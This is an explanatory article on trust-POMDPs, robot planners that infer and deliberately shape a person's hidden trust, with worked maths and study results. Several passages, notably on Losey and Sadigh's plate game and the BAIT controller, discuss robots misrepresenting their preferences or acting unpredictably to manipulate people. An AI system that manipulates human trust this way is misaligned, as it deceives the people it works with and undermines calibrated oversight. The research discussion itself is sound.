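# Trust-POMDPs: robot planning that treats human trust as a hidden state

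## Trust in robots and decisions with hidden information

A trust-POMDP is a planning model for a robot that works with a person and cannot directly observe how much that person trusts it. The robot estimates trust from the person's actions and chooses its own actions partly for their effect on that trust. POMDP stands for "partially observable Markov decision process", a general framework for making decisions step by step when some relevant facts are hidden. The model dates from 2018 and comes from research on human-robot collaboration.

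The trust-POMDP in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) was prompted by a task in which people cleared a table together with a robot arm. The table held plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The arm could handle all of them, but people new to the robot did not know this, and they stopped it when it moved towards the wine glass because they were afraid the glass would fall and break. A better gripper would not have helped. Chen and colleagues concluded that the robot should keep track of the person's trust and influence it, in this case by showing what it could do before it went for the glass.

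### Trust and reliance

Researchers have defined trust as an expectation, an attitude, an intention and a behaviour, and the choice matters if a robot is to infer it. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that underlies much of the later work on robots, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude: a person feels able to count on someone or something else to further their aims, even though the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Both conditions affect how much trust a person needs. Letting a robot pick up a sealed plastic bottle takes hardly any trust because the bottle can fall without harm, but a wine glass requires more because it could break.

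The main rival definition, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed in 1995, makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is already an intention to act. Lee and See separate trust from intention, using a chain from social psychology: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this chain. Reliance, or letting the robot or machine act, is the behaviour, and it also depends on other factors, such as workload and the person's confidence in their own skill. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it isn't worth the effort.

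Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, makes a similar distinction between the degree of trust, which only the person who trusts can know directly, and the act of trust, which anyone can observe. A robot can observe only the act. It can detect that someone has stopped its arm, but it can't tell whether they doubted the robot or just preferred to move that object themselves.

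Trust also depends on the task. In Xu's example, people may trust a vacuuming robot to sweep the floor but would not trust it to open the door and greet guests. Trust in a machine mostly concerns its competence, whereas trust in a colleague also concerns the colleague's motives. In their model, Chen and colleagues assume that, because the person and robot share a goal, the person does not expect deliberate deception and trust depends mainly on how able the robot seems. This assumption is convenient, but it fits less well with a robot that chooses its actions for their effect on trust.

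When people's trust in a machine does not match its ability, they can make two kinds of error. Disuse means rejecting a capable machine, as operators did when they refused to use automated controllers in paper mills. Over-reliance, also called misuse, means depending on a machine that is not capable enough for the job. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted their autopilot and did not take control while it crashed their Airbus A320. They also describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Disuse can be dangerous as well as inefficient. Xu mentions fatal train derailments in which people had switched off the automatic alerts after too many false alarms.

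The remedy is calibration, Lee and See's term for a match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. The table task's scoring gives a rough idea of what good calibration would require. The team gains 3 points if the robot clears a wine glass, loses 9 if it breaks the glass, and gets nothing if the person takes over. The person should therefore let the robot try only if its chance of success is above 75 per cent (own calculation). Someone who thinks the robot has a 70 per cent chance is right to stop it. If the robot never fails, stopping it forfeits 3 points. If it fails nine times in ten, letting it try loses 7.8 points on average (own calculation), so too much trust is the worse mistake in this task.

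### Choosing actions when part of the state is hidden

A robot that wants to change somebody's trust has to accept that the benefit comes later. The standard tool for weighing later benefits against immediate ones is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five ingredients:

- a set of states S, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function p(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
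- a reward r(s, a), the score for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever happened before. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In an MDP it assigns an action to every state, and the best policy is the one with the highest value, meaning the highest expected sum of discounted rewards:

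v(s₀) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

E stands for the average over all possible random outcomes. Chen and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99. With five objects on the table, the reward for the last one is still worth 96 per cent of what it would have been worth at the first step (own calculation), so the robot loses very little by leaving the wine glass until the end.

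The soil around a houseplant's roots is either moist or dry, which gives two states. The owner can water the plant or leave it alone. Moist soil may dry out overnight, and watering soil that is already moist rots the roots. The owner values a thriving plant. If there is a gauge at the roots, this is an easy MDP because the owner can read the gauge before deciding whether to water.

Most owners have no gauge, so they look at the leaves, which can droop for several reasons. The problem is now a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a kind of problem that Karl Johan Åström first described in 1965. A POMDP keeps the parts of the MDP and adds a set of observations O (drooping leaves, firm leaves) and an observation function p(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′.

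Since the owner cannot act on the state, the owner acts on a belief: a probability for each state that might be the true one. Suppose that the owner starts out thinking it equally likely that the soil is moist or dry and leaves the plant alone for a night, and that moist soil dries out overnight with probability 0.2. By morning, before any look at the leaves, the probability of dry soil has risen from 0.5 to 0.6. Suppose further that leaves droop 80 per cent of the time over dry soil and 20 per cent of the time over moist soil. If the leaves are drooping, the probability of dry soil goes up to 0.86; if they are firm, it falls to 0.27. In symbols, the new belief b′ follows from the old belief b like this:

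b′(s′) ∝ p(o | s′, a) × Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum on the right is the overnight prediction, and the factor in front of it corrects that prediction based on the leaves. The sign ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. The belief already contains everything in the plant's history that bears on the next decision, so there is no need to keep a separate record of that history.

A policy for a POMDP gives an action for every belief. For the plant, the policy might be to water if the probability of dry soil is above 0.7, do nothing if it is below 0.3, and otherwise feel the soil with a finger. Feeling the soil does nothing for the plant itself and is useful only because it helps the owner make a better choice afterwards. A POMDP needs no separate rule for information-gathering actions, because the expected value of a policy already includes the later rewards from better-informed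 choices.

In a trust-POMDP, the person's trust is the hidden state, like the soil moisture, and what the person does when the robot reaches for something is the observation, like the leaves.

### From measuring trust to planning with it

Planners could not use trust until it could be calculated, and the first steps towards this came from the study of industrial control rooms. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, studied how operators choose between manual and automatic control after a fault. They used time-series analysis to derive a "trust transfer function", which describes how trust changes over time. In a thesis supervised by Moray, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) ran four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. The effects of faults on trust spread over several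 trials but were not permanent. A model that combined trust with the operators' self-confidence and individual leanings accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in their use of the three automatic controllers.

This work modelled trust as depending on the past and linked it measurably to behaviour. It also showed that trust alone does not determine what people do, as the model included self-confidence from the start. It could not track trust from moment to moment, because the models needed operators to rate their trust. Xu points out that running such a regression every few seconds would mean asking people for ratings just as often.

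Munjal Desai, Holly Yanco and their colleagues studied the question with mobile robots on search-and-rescue tasks, making the robots unreliable at chosen times. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) found that drops in reliability changed both trust and the way people switched between levels of autonomy. Participants tied trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance, which is odd if trust is a judgement about the robot. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) argued that measuring trust with a questionnaire after the run hides changes during it. They instead had participants report at regular intervals whether their trust had gone up, gone down or stayed the same, and added up the answers. With this running measure, they found that early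 drops in reliability affected trust differently from later ones.

The same experiments are relevant to the difference between trust and reliance. Yanco reports in *Designing Robots for Humans* that when the robot displayed its own confidence to the operators, their trust did not change, but they made better choices about when to drive the robot themselves.

Desai's participants still had to press buttons to report their trust. In 2015 Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek of McGill University presented OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, which can estimate trust during the work, including between reports. OPTIMo represents a supervisor's trust as a hidden number between 0 and 1 and keeps a belief over it, which it updates every few seconds in the same two steps as in the houseplant example. First it shifts the belief according to the robot's recent performance and whether that performance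 has improved or worsened. Then it corrects the belief with any evidence from the supervisor, which can be a takeover, a button press for trust gained or lost, or an occasional rating. Takeovers made for other reasons, such as steering the robot to a new target, count for less. Xu fitted the model to each person separately. For one participant, three seconds of good performance raised trust by 0.0064 and the onset of a failure lowered it by 0.0118.

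Xu tested OPTIMo on 21 people, mostly roboticists, who supervised a simulated drone as it followed coastlines, roads and forest paths. Half of each person's sessions were used to fit the model and half to test it. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions of reported trust were off by an average of 0.16 when it updated every three seconds and 0.12 when it updated once per session. A regression of Lee and Moray's type was off by 0.32 with similar information, but a version that pooled all participants and also received an outside measure of the drone's performance did about as well as OPTIMo, at 0.14. OPTIMo's predictions correlated significantly with the reports for only a third of the participants, but five test reports per person are too few to draw a firm conclusion from that. The evidence is firmer that takeovers tracked reported trust much more closely than the robot's own count of its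 failures did. This agrees with Desai's odd finding and supports the idea of inferring trust from interventions.

According to *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024), models of this kind have no mathematical account of how trust settles over repeated collaboration with the same robot. This criticism applies to OPTIMo's update rule, in which a given performance shifts trust by the same expected amount in the tenth session as in the first, at least away from the ends of the scale.

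Xu also made robots respond to the estimate. When a supervisor's trust fell below a threshold, the robot slowed down and smoothed its steering until trust recovered. This fixed rule took effect only after trust had fallen. It did not compare how the robot's possible actions would affect trust, or account for the later value of that trust.

Chen and colleagues supplied that comparison. They presented the first trust-POMDP in Chicago in March 2018, in *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, and their longer paper, the one with the wine glass and the points, extended it to robots that fail. They say they "close the loop" between modelling trust and deciding what to do. The estimate of trust became part of the state over which the robot plans, so the robot can work out before it moves that a person who would stop it from moving the wine glass now may let it do so after it has moved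 three bottles.

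## Trust as a hidden variable in the robot's model

### The table-clearing task

In the table-clearing task, the robot arm has five objects to remove: three water bottles, the fish can and the wine glass. At each step it moves towards one of those that remain. The person sees which object it is heading for and then either stays put or intervenes, which means picking the object up and putting it on the tray themselves. The task ends when the table is empty. Chen and colleagues tell the person in advance how the team scores:

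| | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A success always scores higher than an intervention because it saves the person effort. Dropping a bottle loses no points, but dropping a can does because it spills fish on the floor. To maximize points, a person should let the arm try a bottle however clumsy it looks, but let it try the can only if they expect it to succeed more than two times in three (own calculation). This threshold is slightly lower than the one for the glass.

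### From the whole history to one number

The model starts as an MDP for a team of two. The visible state x records which objects are still on the table, aᴿ is the robot's action and aᴴ is the person's. The next state depends on both actions, through p(x′ | x, aᴿ, aᴴ), and so does the reward. The robot cannot choose aᴴ, so it has to predict it. In the most general form, the person's policy is

πᴴ(aᴴ | x, aᴿ, h)

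The person's policy is the probability that they take action aᴴ, given the visible state, the robot's current move and the history h of everything the two have done so far and how it turned out. The robot does not know this policy in advance, so it looks for the actions that do best on average over the policies the person might be following.

The history makes this unmanageable. The arm can go for five objects in 120 different orders, and each attempt can end in success, failure or an intervention, so even this small task can run in 29,160 different ways (own calculation). Chen and colleagues get round the problem by assuming that "trust is a compact approximation of the interaction history". They write trust as θ and put it in the place of h:

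πᴴ(aᴴ | x, aᴿ, h) = πᴴ(aᴴ | x, aᴿ, θ)

The right-hand side is the behaviour model. If the equation holds, two people with different pasts but the same trust will stop the arm equally often.

Trust changes during the task, so the model also needs trust dynamics:

e′ = performance(x′, x, aᴿ, aᴴ)

θ′ ~ p(θ′ | θ, e′)

Here e′ is the outcome of the latest step, such as "the robot moved a bottle" or "the person intervened at the glass", and ~ means "is drawn from". The new level of trust depends on the old level and this outcome, and on nothing earlier.

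The state of the trust-POMDP is the pair s = (x, θ). The robot sees x and keeps a belief over θ. Written out in full, the probability of moving from one pair to another is

p(x′, θ′ | x, θ, aᴿ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ | x, aᴿ, θ) × p(x′ | x, aᴿ, aᴴ) × p(θ′ | θ, e′)

where the sum runs over the person's possible actions. The behaviour model gives the chance that the person steps in, the middle factor gives the result of the attempt, and the trust dynamics give the change in trust. For the robot's purposes, the person is now part of the environment. With five objects and seven levels of trust, the table task has 224 such pairs (own calculation).

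Suppose the robot never drops anything, and people with low trust stop it at the glass six times in ten, while people with high trust stop it two times in ten. Reaching for the glass then earns 1.2 points on average at low trust and 2.4 at high trust. The reward table gives no points for trust itself, so trust affects the robot's choices only through differences like this one. If people truthfully told the robot at every step how much they trusted it, θ would be observable and an ordinary MDP would be enough.

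The model rests on four assumptions: trust summarizes the interaction history, a single number can represent trust, only the robot's performance changes it, and the person does not suspect deception.

### The same trust after a short and a long history

Two people might both trust the arm at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, though one has watched it for five minutes and the other has worked with it for a year, with mixed results. If the arm then drops a can, the newcomer's trust would probably fall further, but a model that stores only the 0.5 predicts the same fall for both.

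Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, keep the two apart by representing trust with a Beta distribution. This is a probability distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1, and two running totals fix its shape: α for good experiences with the robot and β for bad ones. The predicted level of trust is the mean of the distribution:

trust = α / (α + β)

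A success adds wˢ to α, and a failure adds wᶠ to β. For most people, wᶠ is larger than wˢ. Guo and Yang illustrate the model with wˢ = 20 and wᶠ = 50. With these values, one failure lowers trust from 0.50 to 0.33 for a newcomer with α = β = 50, but only to 0.48 for someone with α = β = 500 (own calculation).

They tested the model on data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones for 100 trials and reported their trust after each one. Its typical error was 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale, lower than that of Lee and Moray's time-series model or OPTIMo, although it used each person's own reports from a training period.

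Chen and colleagues found a related pattern in their table-clearing task, where the same success raised trust more if it came early. A model that represents trust as a single number can still allow for this, because trust is usually higher late in the task and has less room to rise. A single number is probably adequate for a stranger who clears five objects with the arm, but much less so for someone who shares a kitchen with a robot for months.

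### Bottles but not glass

Some people will let the arm take every bottle and stop it every time it goes for the glass. It looks as though they need two trust values, but the behaviour model can describe them with one, because it has separate coefficients for each kind of object. Chen and colleagues calculate the person's confidence that the robot will succeed with object j as

bⱼ = S(γⱼθ + ηⱼ)

where S is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The same θ can therefore give high confidence for a bottle and low confidence for the glass. The heavy penalty for a broken glass makes the person more cautious still.

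In the formula, confidence about the bottles and confidence about the glass always change together. When the robot handles three bottles successfully, θ rises, and confidence about the glass rises with it. The formula does not fit someone who thinks "of course it can lift a bottle" and so gains no confidence about the glass, or someone with an unusual idea of which objects are hard to handle.

*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) measured how people's trust in a robot carries over from one task to another. The study showed 32 people a household robot and a simulated self-driving car. Each person watched two demonstrations and rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they trusted the machine to do that task and three others. With the household robot, trust in the observed task differed from trust in another task by an average of 0.28 points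 if the tasks were in the same category and 1.78 points if they were not. After people had watched the car succeed, their trust in the observed task differed from their trust in easier tasks by 1.25 points and from their trust in harder tasks by 2.43. People also judged difficulty differently, and some thought a lemon was harder to pick up than a glass cup. A robot that moves bottles to win trust for moving the glass needs trust to carry over from an easier task to a harder one.

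This does not directly undermine the table-clearing model. Chen and colleagues fitted its coefficients to people doing this same task, so the coefficients already include, on average, whatever trust carried over from bottles to glass. A robot with different objects would have to learn the coefficients again.

Soh and colleagues instead model trust as a function that assigns a level to every task, based on a description of it in words. Similar descriptions get similar levels. In one example, after the robot has steered around obstacles but failed to pick up a lemon, the model predicts trust of 0.86 for "Go to the table" and 0.61 for "Pick up a banana". It also predicts 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon", because the word representations contain no information about physics.

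The model's best version was off by 0.158 on average, on a 0-to-1 scale, for household tasks and people it had not seen before. A model that treated trust as a single changing number, updated much as in OPTIMo, was off by 0.182, and one that assumed constant trust was off by 0.249. Across all the tests, the single-number model achieved between half and three-quarters of the best version's improvement over constant trust (own calculation). It does well for such a simple model, but the participants only rated their trust after two demonstrations and never had to decide whether to intervene.

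A single number for trust can also conflate the robot's capability with its intention. *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which 400 people chose whether to let a simulated drone decide where to fly or give up points to take control. The drones differed in skill and in how much risk they took. Participants who liked risk were more willing to delegate to a drone that seemed to favor risk, and cautious participants were less willing. Overall trust predicted these decisions clearly worse on its own than when combined with perceived capability and intention. Similarly, a person at the table might think the robot arm is able to carry a glass but still stop it if it moves the glass quickly to save time.

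*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) divides trust into capability, predictability and integrity. Chen and colleagues instead average a person's answers to four questionnaire items: how predictable the robot is, how far the person can count on it, how much faith they have in it for similar situations and how much they trust it overall. Somebody who finds the robot predictable but unreliable can therefore get the same average as somebody who finds it reliable but unpredictable. Chen and colleagues accept that several dimensions might be more accurate. Adding dimensions would also enlarge the hidden state, since two variables with seven levels each have 49 combinations instead of seven.

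### Other causes of trust

In the trust dynamics, "performance" includes successes, failures and interventions, each counted separately for each kind of object. It doesn't include how the arm moves, what the robot says or how the person's day is going.

Experiments have found several such influences. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *When To Seek Help*, had people supervise a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves and could ask for help. Their estimates suggest that asking for help with an obstructed object can raise trust, even though the robot has not succeeded at anything. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) compares apologies, promises, explanations and denials as a robot's responses to failure. In the *TIP* (2023) model, a teammate's report of their own trust in a robot can change a person's trust in it, even if that person has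 never watched the robot. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) lists other factors, including culture, emotions, self-confidence, the robot's appearance and demanding surroundings. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, conclude from a similar list that nobody can infer a person's trust directly from how trustworthy the robot is.

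A trust-POMDP can account for some of this without enlarging the hidden part of the state. Apologies and requests for help are the robot's own actions, so they are already known, and the designer can add them to the trust dynamics next to e′. Mangalindan and colleagues do this in their model, where the new trust depends on the old trust, the latest experience, the difficulty of the object and the robot's action.

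Causes of changes in trust are harder to include when the robot cannot see them. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, studied a robot that advised people on whether to wear light or heavy armour while they searched simulated buildings for gunmen. Showing people more of the robot's information can raise their trust, but it can also add to their workload. Akash and colleagues therefore included workload as a second hidden variable. They inferred workload from response times and trust from whether people followed the advice. When a cause gives no such signal, as with a colleague's remark over lunch, the model can only treat the resulting change in trust as noise and correct its belief when the person next behaves unexpectedly.

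### A person who thinks the robot is performing for them

Suppose a person watches the robot arm move three bottles and concludes that it is leaving the glass until they have relaxed. The bottles are now poor evidence of the robot's reliability, since it chose tests it was sure to pass. The model would still raise its estimate of the person's trust after each bottle. If the person then intervened at the glass, the estimate would fall, because the model can attribute an intervention there only to low trust and cannot represent a person who has worked out the robot's strategy.

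*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) uses a small game to examine what such suspicion changes. A robot and a person lay a table in two rounds, and each can carry up to two plates per round. Both want plates on the table, but each would rather the other carried them, and the person does not know how strongly the robot prefers not to carry. What the paper calls a trusting person takes the robot's actions at face value. If it brings only one plate, they infer that it strongly prefers not to carry and bring two themselves in the next round. What the paper calls a rational person knows that the robot may have brought one plate to create that impression.

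In one version, the person starts fairly sure that the robot finds carrying easy. The trick then works on the trusting person, who ends up with 2 points, but not on the rational person, who gets 4 because the robot has to bring all four plates. If the person starts with only a vague idea of how hard carrying is for the robot, the trick works on both, so suspicion protects only someone who already knows something about the robot.

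The two players in the plates game have conflicting interests, whereas the table-clearing team shares a score. The premise is easier to accept in table clearing, because a person who sees why the arm starts with the bottles may not mind. It is much harder to accept when the robot fails on purpose.

*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) splits the hidden state into two variables. One tracks the person's short-term strategy and predicts their next moves, while a slower one tracks how they have come to see the robot. One example is a robot car that asserts its right of way in a lane. The robot can influence people by being unpredictable, but this lowers their trust, so the controller balances influence against trust. In a user study, people trusted the robot more under this controller than under controllers built only for influence, and it performed the task better than controllers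 built only for trust. The split might help because the slower variable could in principle record that a person has begun to suspect the robot's motives.

### Seven levels, two levels or a running count

Chen and colleagues fit trust as a continuous number and then divide it into seven levels for planning. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (Yu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) also uses seven levels, for a self-driving car whose driver can take over. The task itself includes requirements about trust, so a designer needs several levels to separate "not too low" from "high". In the paper's example, the car must visit three junctions in order without letting trust fall too low, and when it reaches the last one, there must be at least an even chance that trust is at level 6 or 7.

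Dividing trust into more levels means more data is needed to estimate how trust changes. With seven levels, a full table of transition probabilities has 42 free entries for each outcome (own calculation). Chen and colleagues instead assume that new trust is a linear function of old trust plus random noise, which takes three parameters per outcome.

With two levels of trust, low and high, the full table has only two free entries per outcome, and the robot's belief is a single number, the probability that trust is high. The entire state in Mangalindan and colleagues' model has eight combinations of trust (low or high), the last experience (good or bad) and the object (easy or hard to reach). Trust grows gradually, and a two-level model can reflect this because the robot's belief can also move gradually, say from 55 to 70 to 85 per cent. Mangalindan and colleagues found that their trust estimates,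 which used only behaviour, matched the pattern of people's own reports.

The Beta distribution records how much experience lies behind a person's trust, which neither set of levels does. In Guo and Yang's version, the totals depend only on the robot's record of successes and failures and four numbers specific to the person: the two starting totals and the amounts wˢ and wᶠ. A robot that had these four numbers could calculate the person's trust without watching them, but it would still need a behaviour model to plan with the result.

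### Fixed types and unreliable advisers

Guo and Yang's four numbers describe the type of person the robot is working with, and they stay the same throughout. Robots had planned with hidden types before the trust-POMDP. Stefanos Nikolaidis, one of its authors, had worked on robots that infer a person's type or preference while working with them. Such a robot has a reason to learn the person's type but no reason to move bottles to change the person's mind, because its model treats the type as fixed. In later work, Nikolaidis and his co-authors used models in which people could adapt by adopting a way of doing the task that the robot had recently shown them. A model of trust lets people's behavior depend on the whole history of their work with the robot. According to *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, planners still often treat people as fixed.

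Artificial agents also have to decide whom to trust. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) studies an agent that receives advice of unknown quality, such as a search robot whose operator suggests where to look. The hidden variable is the adviser's reliability, λ, and the chance that the adviser recommends an action is proportional to exp(λ × the action's value). If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3 points, an adviser with λ = 0 picks at random, one with λ = 1 recommends the best action 67 per cent of the time, and one with λ = 5 almost always recommends it.

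The mathematics is similar to that of a trust-POMDP, but here trust is the agent's own belief about λ, so the agent does not have to infer it. The agent's actions also do not affect the adviser's reliability, which either stays fixed or drifts at random, as it might when an operator gets tired. In a simulated game of tag, an agent without advice scored −10.7. With a poor adviser (λ = 1), agents that did not account for reliability scored between −13.7 and −12.7, while one that learned how much to rely on the advice scored −8.0.

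## How trust changes after success, failure and intervention

A plan that starts with three bottles to build trust depends on an accurate model of how trust changes, and researchers can develop that model only from how people react. They have mainly used three kinds of model, which differ on whether an easy success raises a person's trust when it is low.

### A straight line for each outcome

The straight line with random noise that Chen and colleagues use is called a linear Gaussian model:

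θ′ ~ N(αₑθ + βₑ, σₑ)

N(m, s) is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. The subscript e marks the outcome, and each outcome has its own α, β and σ. There are three kinds of object, and each can lead to a success, a failure or an intervention, so there are nine outcomes and 27 parameters (own calculation).

To estimate them, Chen and colleagues recruited 231 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant watched a video of the arm heading for an object, chose whether to intervene, saw the result and then answered four trust questions from a questionnaire by Muir. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and often failed in another. Half of the trials used orders picked by the researchers, and half used random orders. Nine people failed an attention check or left incomplete data, so 222 remained.

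The model treats the average of the four answers as a noisy measurement of the person's real trust. Chen and colleagues fitted it by Bayesian inference, which gives a probability distribution for each parameter instead of a single best value. They found that trust rose after successes, fell after failures, and stayed the same or dropped slightly after interventions. Failures lowered trust more when it was already high, and successes raised it more when it was low.

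A straight line with slope α and intercept β reproduces this pattern if α is below 1. Suppose that after a failure α = 0.7 and β = 0.7. Someone at 6 on the seven-point scale then drops to 4.9, while someone at 3 drops only to 2.8. Some of this is due to the limits of the scale, since answers cannot go above 7 or below 1.

### Early and late outcomes

When Chen and colleagues moved from videos to a real robot arm with 20 participants, early successes affected trust more than later ones, most clearly for the can and the glass. They call this a primacy effect, a bias that leads people to give a performer more credit for succeeding early.

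This is hard to explain with the straight-line model, which has no memory beyond the current level of trust. The usual rise in trust during the task can account for the effect with successes, but with failures it would produce the opposite effect. In the model, a failure lowers trust more when trust is high, so if trust grows during the task, a late failure should lower it more than an early one. Desai and colleagues found instead that early failures left trust much lower than late ones did. Their measure may exaggerate the difference, because it adds up trust over the whole run, so an early fall counts for longer. If the effect is real, though, the straight-line model cannot produce it.

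In Guo and Yang's Beta model, a failure can lower trust less after more experience, because the running totals α and β grow. These are not the coefficients α and β of Chen's line. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulate a robot that advises a person on protective gear. Each success adds 10 to α and each failure adds 20 to β. In one of their conditions, the person starts with α = 100 and β = 50, a trust of 0.67. A failure at the first step lowers this by 0.08. If the robot instead succeeds 15 times first, trust rises to 0.83, and a failure then lowers it by only 0.05 (own calculation).

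This memory requires only one extra number. Guo and colleagues point out that the pair (α, β) captures everything about the past that affects future trust, so the model is still a Markov process.

The totals also determine where trust ends up. If the robot succeeds with a constant probability r, Guo and Yang show that trust settles at

r wˢ / (r wˢ + (1 − r) wᶠ)

where wˢ and wᶠ are the weights of a success and a failure. With weights of 10 and 20, a robot that succeeds nine times in ten ends up with a trust of 0.82, and one that succeeds half the time with 0.33 (own calculation). If trust is read as an expected success rate, people who weigh failures double go on underrating the robot however long they work with it.

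Guo and Yang assume that the robot's ability never changes, which causes problems over long periods. For example, a newcomer with α = 100 and β = 20 and a veteran with α = 1,000 and β = 200 both have a trust of 0.83. If the robot breaks and fails every time, the newcomer's trust falls to 0.5 after four failures and the veteran's after 40 (own calculation). Few people would keep trusting a robot through 40 consecutive failures. A version for long-term use would need to give old experience less weight over time.

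### Two levels and a table of probabilities

The third model has only two levels of trust, low and high. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, fitted it to 33 people who each supervised the shelf-collecting robot for 71 objects. It is an input-output hidden Markov model. An ordinary hidden Markov model infers a sequence of hidden states from visible outputs, and the input-output version also lets outside events change the odds of moving between states. Here the output is whether the person lets the robot carry on. The inputs are the difficulty of the object (C), the robot's action (a), which is to try or to ask for help, and the resulting experience (E′), good or bad. The trust dynamics are the probabilities

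p(T′ | T, E′, C, a)

where T is the old level of trust and T′ the new one. If b is the robot's belief that trust is high, the belief after the event is

b′ = p(high | high, E′, C, a) × b + p(high | low, E′, C, a) × (1 − b)

Mangalindan and colleagues estimated the probabilities with a form of the Baum-Welch algorithm. It works out how likely each hidden state was at each step under the current probabilities, re-estimates the probabilities from that, and repeats. They used only what people did and kept the participants' trust ratings for a later check. The estimates are below, with standard errors in brackets:

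| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success with easy object | 1.00 (0.04) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Success with hard object | 1.00 (0.04) | 0.64 (0.27) |
| Failure with easy object | 0.29 (0.19) | 0.00 (0.56) |
| Failure with hard object | 0.67 (0.07) | 0.12 (0.30) |
| Request for help, easy object | 1.00 (0.11) | 0.00 (0.34) |
| Request for help, hard object | 1.00 (0.06) | 0.13 (0.17) |

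When the robot failed with an easy object, people with high trust lost it 71 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for a hard object. This makes sense if people expect the robot to handle easy objects. Most of the estimates in the right-hand column are very uncertain. The printed formula for the standard errors omits a matrix inversion that the method requires. This is probably a misprint, because the reported errors are largest for rare events, as they should be.

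### Explanations, apologies and denials

In the 2025 study *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, 16 usable participants each handled 60 deliveries of medicine in a simulated hospital. For each delivery they either sent a robot, which failed a quarter of the time, or steered it themselves. After a failure the robot gave one of four kinds of message. A short explanation might be that it had mixed up the room numbers. A long one described the cause and the remedy, such as a smudged camera that a member of staff had since cleaned. The third kind was an apology with a promise, and the fourth a denial that blamed, for example, the room information it had received. The researchers again used two levels of trust and fitted the model to behaviour:

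| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, short explanation | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Failure, long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Failure, denial | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Person steers the robot | 0.14 | 0.00 |

Denial worked best for preserving high trust, and only the long explanation helped much when trust was low. The researchers advise against false denials but think a truthful one is acceptable, just as it would be from a human colleague who had not made the mistake.

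The ranking is shaky because there were too few failures to separate 0.88 from 0.83. Even if the participants had sent the robot every time, there would have been about 240 failures, or 60 for each kind of message (own calculation), and the model has to divide these between high and low trust. The robot always gave some message after a failure, so the results don't show whether any message is better than silence. Each trial also introduced a robot with a new name, so the participants were judging a fleet. An apology from a robot they would not meet again may matter less than one from a robot they work with every day.

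### Whether easy successes restore trust

In the table-clearing data, moving a bottle raised trust. In the shelf-collecting data, low trust stayed low after an easy success with probability 1, while a hard success restored it with probability 0.64. If the shelf estimates held for the table, moving three bottles would not raise the trust of a person who was worried about the glass. The robot would have to succeed with a difficult object to gain that person's trust, but such a person tends to stop it from trying.

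The gap between the estimates of 0 for easy successes and 0.64 for hard ones is a little over twice its standard error if the two errors are independent (own calculation). This is decent evidence that hard successes do more to restore trust, but much weaker evidence that easy ones do nothing. If the true probability for an easy success were 0.18, two standard errors above zero, three easy successes would restore trust 45 per cent of the time (own calculation). Standard errors are also unreliable for an estimate at the very edge of its range, such as a probability of zero.

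The number of trust levels could explain some of the conflict. On a continuous scale, a bottle can raise trust from 3.1 to 3.4, but a two-level model can represent such a gain only as a small chance of moving from low to high. The delivery study also used two levels, yet it found a 0.21 probability of recovery after a success. That figure combines easy and hard deliveries, so the probability could still differ between them.

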